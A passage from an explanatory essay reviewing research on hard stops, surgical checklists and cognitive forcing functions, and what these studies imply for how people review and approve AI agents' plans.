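The main result could not have revealed the problem, because it counted every order that a clinician gave up as a success. Some patients do need both drugs, including some people with HIV, and about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received them. If a doctor treating one of these patients gave up the order when the stop appeared, the trial counted that as a success too. In the terms used for AI advice, the stop reduced acceptance of wrong orders but also led to the rejection of right ones. The researchers learned of the delays only because they were monitoring patients as well as prescriptions. The main result also did not measure how much bleeding the stop prevented, so nobody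 could weigh that benefit against the four delays.

The hospitals later shifted the extra work to pharmacists, who called doctors who ordered both drugs to discuss whether to change the prescription.

### Hard stops in general, and ways around them

Most published studies of hard stops report some benefit. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes Yale researchers' review of 32 articles. Their definition of a hard stop was broader than Penn's and included stops that a third party could override, so it would cover the one in Strom's trial. Eleven of the 15 studies that looked at how staff delivered care found an improvement, as did half of those that looked at patients' health. Hard stops did better than soft stops in three of four direct comparisons. None of these comparisons measured whether hard stops caused more harm than soft ones, which is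 the question Strom's trial raises.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of alerts in general, covers 69 studies, almost all of which found better prescribing. But it also reports that infections at the site of surgery rose after one hospital introduced an alert to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

Staff also avoid hard stops, or satisfy them without doing what the designers wanted. The Yale review describes a note template that required doctors to record the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy before continuing. Some avoided the template and recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another study, staff seem to have entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered a stop. In a third, many doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when that left contradictory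 information in the patient's notes.

US guidance used to recommend that ordering software display only one patient's record at a time, because doctors who switch between records can end up in the wrong one. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the latest version drops that advice. A randomised trial and several other studies found that the limit did not reduce wrong-patient errors. Doctors who needed a second record reported borrowing a colleague's login or giving orders verbally, which created new risks.

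Scanning the barcode on a patient's wristband works better, but staff can defeat it by scanning a copy of the wristband somewhere else. The software then accepts the scan even if the wrong patient is in the bed. Weatherford and colleagues suggest fingerprints or palm scans for some tasks, because these require the patient to be there. As with Norman's dead man's switch, designers are looking for a signal that is harder to produce when the condition it stands for, here the patient's presence, is not met.

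### The surgical checklist

The best-known step of this kind is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which relies on people instead of software. The team goes through its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items have answers that other people in the room can check, such as whether the blood-oxygen monitor is working or the sponge count is complete. Other items call for judgement. For example, the surgeon has to go over any critical or unexpected steps, much as a user needs to do with an agent's plan.

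Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the improvement. Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local leader, staff training and information about its own weak points. Staff became more careful, and the share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34% to 57%. More than four in ten patients still missed at least one measure, so the checklist cannot have worked as a strict block.

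Hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010, which allowed a much larger test. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The checklist may therefore have reduced deaths slightly in Ontario, but by far less than in the 2009 study, where deaths halved.

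In the first half of 2013, nearly all of the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. A coordinator at the hospital, often a nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed the list. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted these figures in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

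The two sides set out their cases five years later in Urbach, Dimick and colleagues' *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had worked on the original study, argued that the Ontario researchers had looked too soon and had included many minor procedures, such as eye operations, in which few patients die. The second point has some merit, since about 60% of the patients went home the same day. But the Ontario study found no significant fall in deaths among patients who stayed in hospital either, and longer comparison periods gave similar results.

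Haynes and Gawande mainly argued that hospitals have to introduce the checklist well. England required it with little support, and hospitals recorded very high rates of use, but only some used it meaningfully. Scotland made it part of a national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that deaths after surgery there fell by about 37%, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a coaching and team-training programme cut deaths by 22%.

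David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that such results come from selecting the successes. There was no effect on deaths across South Carolina as a whole, and hospitals that finish a long voluntary programme probably differ from those that drop out. At one Dutch hospital, patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had less than half the odds of dying compared with other patients. But a team rushing a dying patient into surgery is less likely to finish a checklist, which would produce the same pattern even if the checklist had no effect.

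A randomised trial of the checklist at two hospitals found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Critics objected that the trial left out patients whose teams had not followed the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, also found mixed results.

The two sides agree on more than one would expect from the debate's title. Urbach and Dimick think that the checklist improves teamwork and that hospitals should keep using it, and Haynes and Gawande accept that it may be impossible to separate its effect from that of the training. The evidence supports the claim that a checklist can help when a team uses it to talk about the patient, but does not support expecting much from a requirement to complete one. However, any disappointing result can be explained by saying that the team did not really engage, much as failed debiasing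 courses can be called too short. Researchers can test this explanation only by measuring engagement separately from completion. The South Carolina researchers tried to do so with staff surveys, and found that deaths fell most where teamwork had improved most.

### When a blocking step works

Re-entering a patient's details is the clearest success among these steps. Its designers had a specific error to prevent, clinicians had to give an answer that differs from patient to patient, and the hospital could check that answer against a record. Each of the other steps lacks at least one of these features, as does pressing "approve" on the office worker's folder plan.

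| | Specific known error | Response required | Record to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification click** | Wrong patient | A click | Patient's record, but a click gives nothing to compare with it |
| **Re-entry** | Wrong patient | Initials, sex and age | Patient's record |
| **Nearly hard stop** | Two drugs together | A call to the pharmacy | Prescriptions show the combination, but not whether the patient needs it |
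| **Surgical checklist** | For some items | Spoken answers | For some items, such as the sponge count |
| **Approving the folder plan** | None | A click | None |

These features are inferred from a few studies, and no trial has varied them one at a time. The New York emergency departments got a fair result from a pause and a click alone, so an answer that carries information may not be essential. But the features help explain why Strom's stop both worked and caused delays. The software could reliably detect the two drugs but had no record of which patients needed both.

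A reviewer of an agent's plan rarely has a single known error to guard against. The folder plan could go wrong because of the duplicates, the archive, the missing backup or the new file names, which might break links in a colleague's spreadsheet. The next plan might be to book flights, which could go wrong in other ways. But some risky actions recur across many tasks, such as deleting files, sending messages to outsiders and spending money. If a plan names such an action clearly, software could detect it, much as a hospital system detects a pair of drugs, and show the reviewer a question about it.

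A specific question could also draw attention away from the rest of the plan. A worker who has thought hard about the deletions may feel they have reviewed the whole plan and miss a fault in the renaming step. Adelman's and Strom's trials cannot show how often this happens, because each measured only the error that its step targeted.

It is also hard to find a question for the worker that requires thought and has an answer the software can check. The software can check the answer to "How many files will this delete?", but the worker can copy it from the plan, just as a doctor can copy initials from the screen. "Which files might a colleague still need?" requires more thought, but the software cannot check the answer. Having the worker type the folder's name before the agent starts would be closest to re-entry. It might catch an agent that is about to tidy the wrong folder, but it would not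 catch a bad definition of "duplicate".

A patient's date of birth exists independently of the doctor's order, so the software can use it as a check. The agent writes the plan, so comparing the worker's answer with the plan tests only whether the worker has read it. If the agent has mistaken the signed contract for a spare copy, its list of duplicates will include the contract, and a worker who repeats that list will pass the check. Checking the answer against the folder would be better, because software could compare the contents of the supposed duplicates and find that the contract differs from the unsigned draft.

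But only the legal team knows that it needs the signed version. The Philadelphia hospitals' later arrangement suggests that the agent could send the legal team a list of the files it proposes to delete, leave those files alone until someone replies, and continue with the rest of the task. Deleting files from a shared folder can usually wait three days for an answer, but making an agent wait while it is repairing a website that has gone down could do more damage than a faulty plan.

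## Making people think before they accept an AI recommendation

Hospital software can catch a wrong-patient order by comparing the doctor's answer with the patient's record. People who ask an AI for advice usually have no right answer on file to compare it with, so they have to judge the advice itself. Buçinca and colleagues ran the founding experiment on whether forcing functions help people do this, and researchers still use it as their starting point.

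### The meal experiment

Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and tried to reduce its carbohydrates. They chose one of about ten ingredients to remove, then one of about ten replacements. The right answer was to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with the option that best combined low carbohydrate with a similar flavour. Someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

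A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates. It explained each suggestion with estimates of how much carbohydrate the replacement would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient that mattered. Given a plate of salmon, rice and green beans, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the beans. Participants could catch this error by comparing the AI's list with the photograph. This is easier than noticing that a plan lacks a backup, because the photograph shows what is missing.

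Buçinca and colleagues compared six conditions. In one, participants had no AI. In two "explanation" designs, they saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of these designs also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In three forcing designs, participants saw the same suggestion and explanation only after they clicked a button (help on demand), gave their own answer, which they could then change (answer first), or waited 30 seconds with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image (delay).

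The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate and 12 who had used only designs that the paper does not report, leaving 199 participants. Each participant answered two blocks of questions, with a different design in each. Each block had 12 scored questions, and the AI was wrong on three of them.

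| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient, all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right ingredient, AI wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Chose the AI's wrong ingredient** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **Right complete decision, all questions** | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| **Right complete decision, AI wrong** | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **Followed the AI's complete wrong suggestion** | – | 30% | 26% |

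When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who answered the same questions without AI. Cognitive forcing closed 19 points of this 41-point gap and reduced overreliance on the AI when choosing the ingredient from 64% to 48%. Both improvements were statistically significant.

The results for the complete decision were weaker. Right answers rose significantly, from 3% to 9%, but the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% could be due to chance. Anyone who followed the AI's complete wrong suggestion had also chosen its wrong ingredient. So of the 64% of answers that chose the wrong ingredient without forcing, 30% copied the whole suggestion and about 34% chose a different replacement. With forcing, the total was 48%, made up of 26% and 22%. Most of the fall therefore seems to have come from people who were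 already rejecting part of the AI's suggestion. Nobody tested this comparison, but it is discouraging for plan review, where the user who most needs help is the one who would approve the whole plan unchanged.

### What happened when the AI was right

Forcing made almost no difference to the score across all questions, 57% against 56%. Since people did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. Buçinca and colleagues give no separate figure for those questions, but it follows from the totals. The AI was wrong on 25% of questions and right on 75%, so the share of right ingredients when the AI was right is:

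- with explanations, (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72
- with forcing, (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

The same calculation for the complete decision gives 46% with explanations and 41% with forcing, so forcing may have led people to reject about five percentage points more of the AI's right advice. These figures are approximate because the published averages are rounded and adjusted for differences between participants. The five-point gap is also untested and could easily be chance, since the totals have standard errors of about two points.

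*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), a later paper from other researchers, says the experiment found that forcing also reduced reliance on correct predictions. The arithmetic suggests this, but the published results don't support so strong a claim. The paper also offers a different account of why forcing might work, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain, and a forcing function changes that effort.

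The gain and the loss cancelled out because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If an agent's plans were sound 95% of the time and forcing had the same effects on a reviewer, the reviewer would make more mistakes overall. Forcing might still be worthwhile if approving a faulty plan does enough extra harm.

### Better judgement or more reluctance

Researchers can use signal detection theory to tell whether a forcing function improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious. Psychologists apply the theory to tasks where people must distinguish a signal from noise, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

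The theory needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that a person follows, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that the person follows. F is the overreliance rate under another name. A function called Z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Two measures then describe the person's behaviour:

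- discrimination, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- response bias, c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Someone who follows 80% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice has a d′ of zero, because they can't tell the two apart. Someone who follows 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 2. A negative c means the person tends to accept advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

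Putting the derived figures from the meal experiment into these formulas gives the following.

| | Ingredient, explanations | Ingredient, forcing | Complete decision, explanations | Complete decision, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right advice followed (H)** | 72% | 67% | 46% | 41% |
| **Wrong advice followed (F)** | 64% | 48% | 30% | 26% |
| **Discrimination (d′)** | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
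| **Response bias (c)** | −0.47 | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

For the ingredient, people became more reluctant to follow the AI, and they also seem to have become better at telling when to follow it. If only their reluctance had changed, they would have followed about 57% of the right advice instead of 67%. But d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was still low. A rough estimate from the published standard errors suggests that its rise could be due to chance, while the increase in reluctance probably was not.

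For the complete decision, discrimination did not change at all. People simply followed less of the AI's advice, right or wrong. (The values of c for the two decisions are not comparable, since it is harder to match the AI on both choices than on one.)

The difference may be because participants could check the ingredient by looking at the photograph. To check the replacement, they would have needed to know how much carbohydrate each option contained and how similar it would taste, and they depended largely on the AI for that information. This would fit the evidence from medicine that reflection helps people use knowledge they already have but doesn't fill gaps in it. It would also suggest that a forcing function helps an office worker with the parts of an agent's plan that they can check against the folder, and only slows them down on the rest.

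Later experiments have mostly found changes in how readily people accept advice rather than in how well they judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was also right 75% of the time, using interfaces that differed in how much of the AI's advice they broke down for the user. Breaking down more of the advice changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell when it was wrong. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. They followed about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, almost the same as the people who saw explanations in the meal experiment.

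Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that a recommendation can also change how much evidence people require. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the designs, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. Adding a tool for exploring other interpretations did not undo this shift.

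Another group in the experiment could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. They kept about the same standard of evidence as people working without AI, though they averaged 48.5 seconds per question, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation. Material meant to prompt further thought may therefore have little effect once people can see a recommendation.

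### Answering first

The three forcing designs in the meal experiment are meant to work in different ways. Their results did not differ significantly, but only about 44 participants used each design, and each participant saw just three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Later studies have tested some of the ideas behind the designs separately.

Having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the suggestion becomes the starting point for their thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also expected that people who had committed to an answer would be curious why the AI disagreed, and so would read its explanation carefully.

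People who already have an answer tend to reject advice that contradicts it, whether the advice is good or bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's own judgement, people kept their answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but changed it in only 34% of the cases where the AI was right. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4, meaning that people were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.6, meaning that they leaned strongly towards rejecting both.

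Berger and colleagues propose asking the person and the AI separately. Whenever the two disagree, a second person who doesn't see the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers calculate that in all ten datasets this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

The tiebreaker procedure was worse at catching the AI's mistakes, however. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice and decided for themselves. The procedure still did better overall because it accepted far more of the AI's right answers, which were much more common than its wrong ones. That is a good trade-off for sorting hotel reviews into real and fake, but rare mistakes matter more than average accuracy when deciding whether an agent may delete a shared folder.

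A trial with doctors found no clear advantage in having them give their own assessment before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that the researchers had adapted for diagnosis. Some clinicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, while others gave theirs first. In both groups, the AI then compared the two assessments and commented on each.

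Clinicians who answered first averaged 82% with the AI's help, those who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85%, and those who used only conventional resources averaged 75%. The three-point gap between the two AI groups was not significant, but the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Seeing the AI's answer early helps when the answer is good, and the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group that used it. The trial did not measure how the order affected clinicians when the AI was wrong, which is when answering first is meant to help.

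Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could anchor on the clinician's diagnoses. In 58 of the cases, they checked whether all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the list the AI was supposed to produce independently. This happened in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when the clinician went first. A doctor who enters a wrong diagnosis may therefore see the AI repeat it in what looks like an independent second opinion.

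Before seeing the agent's plan, an office worker could list the steps they would take to tidy the shared folder. If they wrote "make a copy of everything", they would have a good chance of noticing that the plan lacks a backup. But the interface would have to hide the list from the agent until the plan was finished, or the agent might build its plan around it. The worker would also be doing part of the job they had handed to the agent, which most people will tolerate only when a mistake would be serious.

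### Help on demand and delay

Help on demand is based on the finding that people tend to resist advice they did not ask for when it contradicts their own view. Buçinca and colleagues hoped that people who had asked for the AI's suggestion would pay more attention to the explanation. They described this design as a light form of forcing.

Choosing when to consult the AI does not protect people from its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with doctors trained in AI. They could choose whether to consult a language model's suggestions on six cases and were free to reject them. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, half of the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose suggestions had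 no deliberate errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases that contained them.

The trial had no group that saw the suggestions automatically, so it cannot show whether the choice helped. The design also suits agents poorly, because a worker can complete a diagnosis or meal task without the AI's suggestion but can't review a plan without seeing it. Hiding the plan behind a "show plan" button would mainly make it easier to approve the plan without reading it.

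The 30-second delay is meant to give people time to form their own answer, which they can then compare with the AI's. It encourages them to answer first but doesn't require it. An earlier experiment cited by Buçinca and colleagues found that people were more accurate when an algorithm was slow to respond.

Participants in the meal experiment could think about the photograph in front of them while they waited. An agent may spend several minutes looking through files before it produces a plan, but most users will do something else in the meantime. A greyed-out "approve" button delays the user's approval instead of the AI's suggestion. The worker has already seen the plan when the 30 seconds begin, so it is too late to form an independent view. An interface that copied the successful version would show the worker the folder and the original request for half a minute before revealing the plan.

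### Leaving part of the work to the person

A designer can leave out part of the AI's explanation, rather than delay all of it, so that the user has to supply what is missing. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) presents partial explanations as a way to reduce overreliance. People might think harder about an explanation they have to complete than one they can skim, but they might also ignore the gaps.

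Designers can also withhold the AI's answer and ask the person about parts of the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on 122 questions about which the AI was unsure, of which it had got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped considerably on the questions it had got right but did not meaningfully help on the others, where people adopted a wrong answer more often than not. This pattern did not appear when participants answered smaller questions that made up the problem, without seeing the AI's answers.

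Withholding the recommendation does not always reduce overreliance, though. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants who saw an explanation without a recommendation overrelied more than those who saw both. But people who mostly received explanations alone learned more about the task, which suggests that they were paying attention and that overreliance is not always a sign of laziness. A worker might carefully follow an agent's reasons for treating two files as duplicates and still be persuaded when the agent is wrong.

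The form of an explanation matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. When the model listed several possible diagnoses instead, the radiologists were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions. Doctors routinely use such lists to keep an open mind, and a checklist of 25 possible diagnoses helped in one of the clinical experiments, but there the doctors had to choose among the possibilities themselves. When an AI lists several diagnoses and also recommends one, the list may just make the recommendation look well considered.

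Software can also describe a risk without telling the user what to do about it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports a 2022 experiment in which clinicians and laypeople decided whether to call the police to mental health emergencies. Both groups tended to follow a biased AI when it recommended calling the police. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions remained unbiased. Similarly, an agent working on the shared folder could report that 40 pairs of files have the same name but different contents, and let the worker choose which to keep. The worker couldn't make that choice just by pressing "approve", though nothing would force them to think about it.

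### Experts

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for a small fee. Professionals are harder to mislead, but not by much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

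| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% rated correctly | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience had little effect on radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have trouble telling which radiologists could catch an error. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time.

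Skill at a task also doesn't seem to make people more cautious about recommendations. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but a recommendation lowered their standard of evidence as much as anyone else's. The more knowledgeable participants were members of the public, not professionals, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, an experienced administrator will catch more faulty plans than a new employee but will be just as inclined to accept a plan because the agent proposed it.

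### Who benefits, and who objects

People in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex than the explanations (2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64), but they didn't find the task harder. On average, they trusted the AI less with forcing (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were less inclined to use the system often, but neither of these differences was significant.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how much people like a design and how well it works. The evidence is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do better with designs that they trusted less, liked less and found more demanding. Lower trust is not bad in itself, since an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time deserves some distrust. A company that chooses its approval screen by asking users which one they prefer will probably choose one with which they catch fewer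 errors.

The researchers also worried that cognitive forcing might mainly help people already inclined to think hard. So they gave participants a short questionnaire on Need for Cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them into high-scoring and low-scoring halves.

| | High, explanations | High, forcing | Low, explanations | Low, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
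| **Chose the AI's wrong ingredient** | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| **Right ingredient, AI wrong** | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| **Right complete decision, AI wrong** | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| **Trust in the AI (out of 5)** | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

All four changes were significant for people high in Need for Cognition, but only the rise in right ingredients was significant for people low in it. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing benefits people who enjoy thinking more than it benefits those who do not.

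The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The researchers tested the effect of forcing within each half, and a significant result in only one half does not show that the halves differ. Forcing raised the rate of finding the right ingredient by 21 points in one half and 17 points in the other. People high in Need for Cognition also overrelied more to begin with, which the theory would not predict. People low in Need for Cognition followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions partly because they made more mistakes of their own.

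Buçinca and colleagues suggest tailoring the intervention to the person. People low in Need for Cognition did not give lower ratings when forcing was used, so they might accept a stricter version. Software could apply the stricter version to anyone who approves long plans within a second or two, which would be more practical than giving staff a personality questionnaire before letting them approve an agent's plans.

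### Reviews and rewards

Reviews of the wider research give no reason to expect a reliable benefit from changing the interface. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) covers experiments with many kinds of intervention, including forcing functions. It assesses them by appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, reduced it in five and had no clear effect in six.

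Broader meta-analyses are less useful here because they compare overall performance. By that measure, the forcing and explanation groups in the meal experiment would look almost the same, at 57% and 56%, even though one group caught more than three times as many of the AI's mistakes. One such meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), covered 370 results and found that the value of combining people with AI depends on how capable each is and on the type of task. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) builds on it by using AI agents to find new studies of people working with AI and add them to a running total.

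If people see no reason to make the effort, an employer could try paying them for it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses for working independently of the AI. A fixed bonus reduced reliance on the AI whether or not the AI was more likely to be right, and performance fell. Some participants also got around the scheme by submitting their own answers to collect the bonus and then copying the AI's advice. Bonuses worked better when they varied with the task, so that people had a reason to work independently where their own judgement was likely to help.

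People in the meal experiment could also find the right answer unusually easily if they stopped to think. Each question had at most one error, which a person could find in a photograph within seconds. An agent's plan may contain several errors or none, and each may depend on files that the reviewer has not opened. Ghosh and colleagues therefore put their forcing questions to people reviewing an AI's written plan.

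## Making people question an AI's written plan

In summer 2025, Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, and most participants had to answer a question about each plan before giving a final verdict. The researchers present the study as an extension of the meal experiment, but they wrongly describe that experiment as making people consider why the AI might be wrong.

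### Five tasks and three planted errors

Each task came with source material, such as a news article or a file of customer reviews. Participants clicked a button and saw the AI's plan, followed by a finished draft that carried it out. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had written both in advance, so everyone reviewed the same plans and drafts. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors by telling the model what kind of mistake to put in the plan.

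| Task | Error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Announce three improvements at a library | None |
| Report on user reviews of a productivity app | **Wrong step:** emphasise the positives, although many reviews are complaints |
| Write a persuasive essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summarise a council meeting for the mayor | **Missing step:** list the follow-up actions, which the task asked for |
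| Summarise an article about new research on Anne Frank's death | **Irrelevant steps:** sort the article into themes, and stress the symbolic importance of her diary |

The paper also lists a fourth kind of error, steps in the wrong order, but none of the five plans contained one. All four kinds could occur in the office worker's folder plan. Keeping only the newest copy of each file is a wrong step if the older copy is the signed contract, and the plan is missing a backup step. Renaming every file is an irrelevant step if the worker only wanted less clutter. A plan that backed up the files after deleting the duplicates would have its steps in the wrong order.

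To notice a missing step, a reviewer has to compare the plan with the request or with their own idea of how to do the job. This comparison is easier for researchers, who can use a model answer that a worker reviewing a new plan doesn't have. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), for example, checks agents' plans against plans that people wrote for the same tasks.

Each kind of error appeared in only one task, so the experiment cannot show which kind is hardest to find.

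### Naming an assumption or imagining a failure

After reading the plan and draft, participants rated how close they were to ready. What happened next depended on their group.

| Group | What participants did before their final verdict | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumption question** | Picked at least one step and identified an assumption behind it | 45 |
| **What-if question** | Picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed | 50 |
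| **Both** | Answered the assumption question, then the what-if question | 59 |
| **Control** | Clicked "Proceed" | 60 |

The faulty step in the plan for the app reviews was the fifth of six. Participants in the assumption group who picked it saw the question "What assumptions underlie plan step 5" and could tick one or both of these answers, or write their own:

- "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important."
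- "Presenting a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive."

The what-if group saw the same two questions for every task: "Which is the most critical step in the plan?" and "What happens if this step fails or changes?" They answered the second in a few words of their own, and "No impact" was an acceptable answer.

Neither question had a right answer, so participants could move on without finding anything wrong. Someone in the assumption group could answer the question for the harmless first step and never look closely at the fifth. On average, though, people in this group answered it for more than one step per task, which suggests that many took the question seriously.

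Participants then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error, and used it to measure overreliance and underreliance. Participants could write "No feedback", but good feedback could earn a bonus, which may have encouraged some to find fault with sound plans.

### No clear improvement over a "Proceed" button

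The assumption group did best on every measure in the raw results, but few of the differences were statistically significant.

| | Order of the groups, best first | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| **Overreliance** | Assumption question lowest, what-if question highest, the other two in between | Assumption and what-if |
| **Underreliance** | Assumption, both, what-if, control | None |
| **Accurate feedback, all tasks** | Assumption, both, control, what-if | Assumption and what-if |

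No forcing question differed significantly from the control on any of these measures. According to the paper's abstract, the assumption question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the tests show only that people overrelied less with it than with the what-if question. The assumption question may have reduced overreliance, the what-if question may have increased it, or both.

The gap in overreliance between those two groups was fairly large, about 15 to 19 percentage points if the rate across both groups (p) was between 20% and 80%. This estimate comes from the published effect size (Cramér's V), which is 0.19. For two groups of similar size, the gap is about 2 × 0.19 × √(p(1 − p)).

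This result is less certain than the published significance level (p = 0.008) suggests. That p-value matches a calculation that treats 95 people's reviews of three faulty plans as 285 independent reviews. But someone who misses one error is probably more likely to miss the next, so 285 reviews by 95 people provide less information than one review each from 285 people.

The experiment could also have missed a real benefit over the control. With groups of 45 and 60 people, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more, even if all the reviews were independent. A forcing question that helped people catch one more faulty plan in ten would be valuable, but this experiment would probably not have detected it.

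The what-if question may have done worse because it directs attention to the step that seems most critical, which may not be the flawed one. A participant reviewing the app report might reasonably choose the step of reading and sorting the reviews. Imagining that step failing would confirm that it matters, but wouldn't lead the participant to the step where the AI was told to emphasise the positives. In the folder plan, the worker might pick the first step, listing the files, because everything else depends on it. The assumption question lets people examine any step, including one that looks minor.

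Ghosh and colleagues also counted how often people changed their rating of the plan and draft after the forcing step. The assumption group did so significantly more often than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for differences between individuals. A changed rating is also poor evidence that the forcing step helped, because a person can change it in the wrong direction. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their ratings less often, perhaps because they had thought harder the first time.

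### A statistical model with the opposite result

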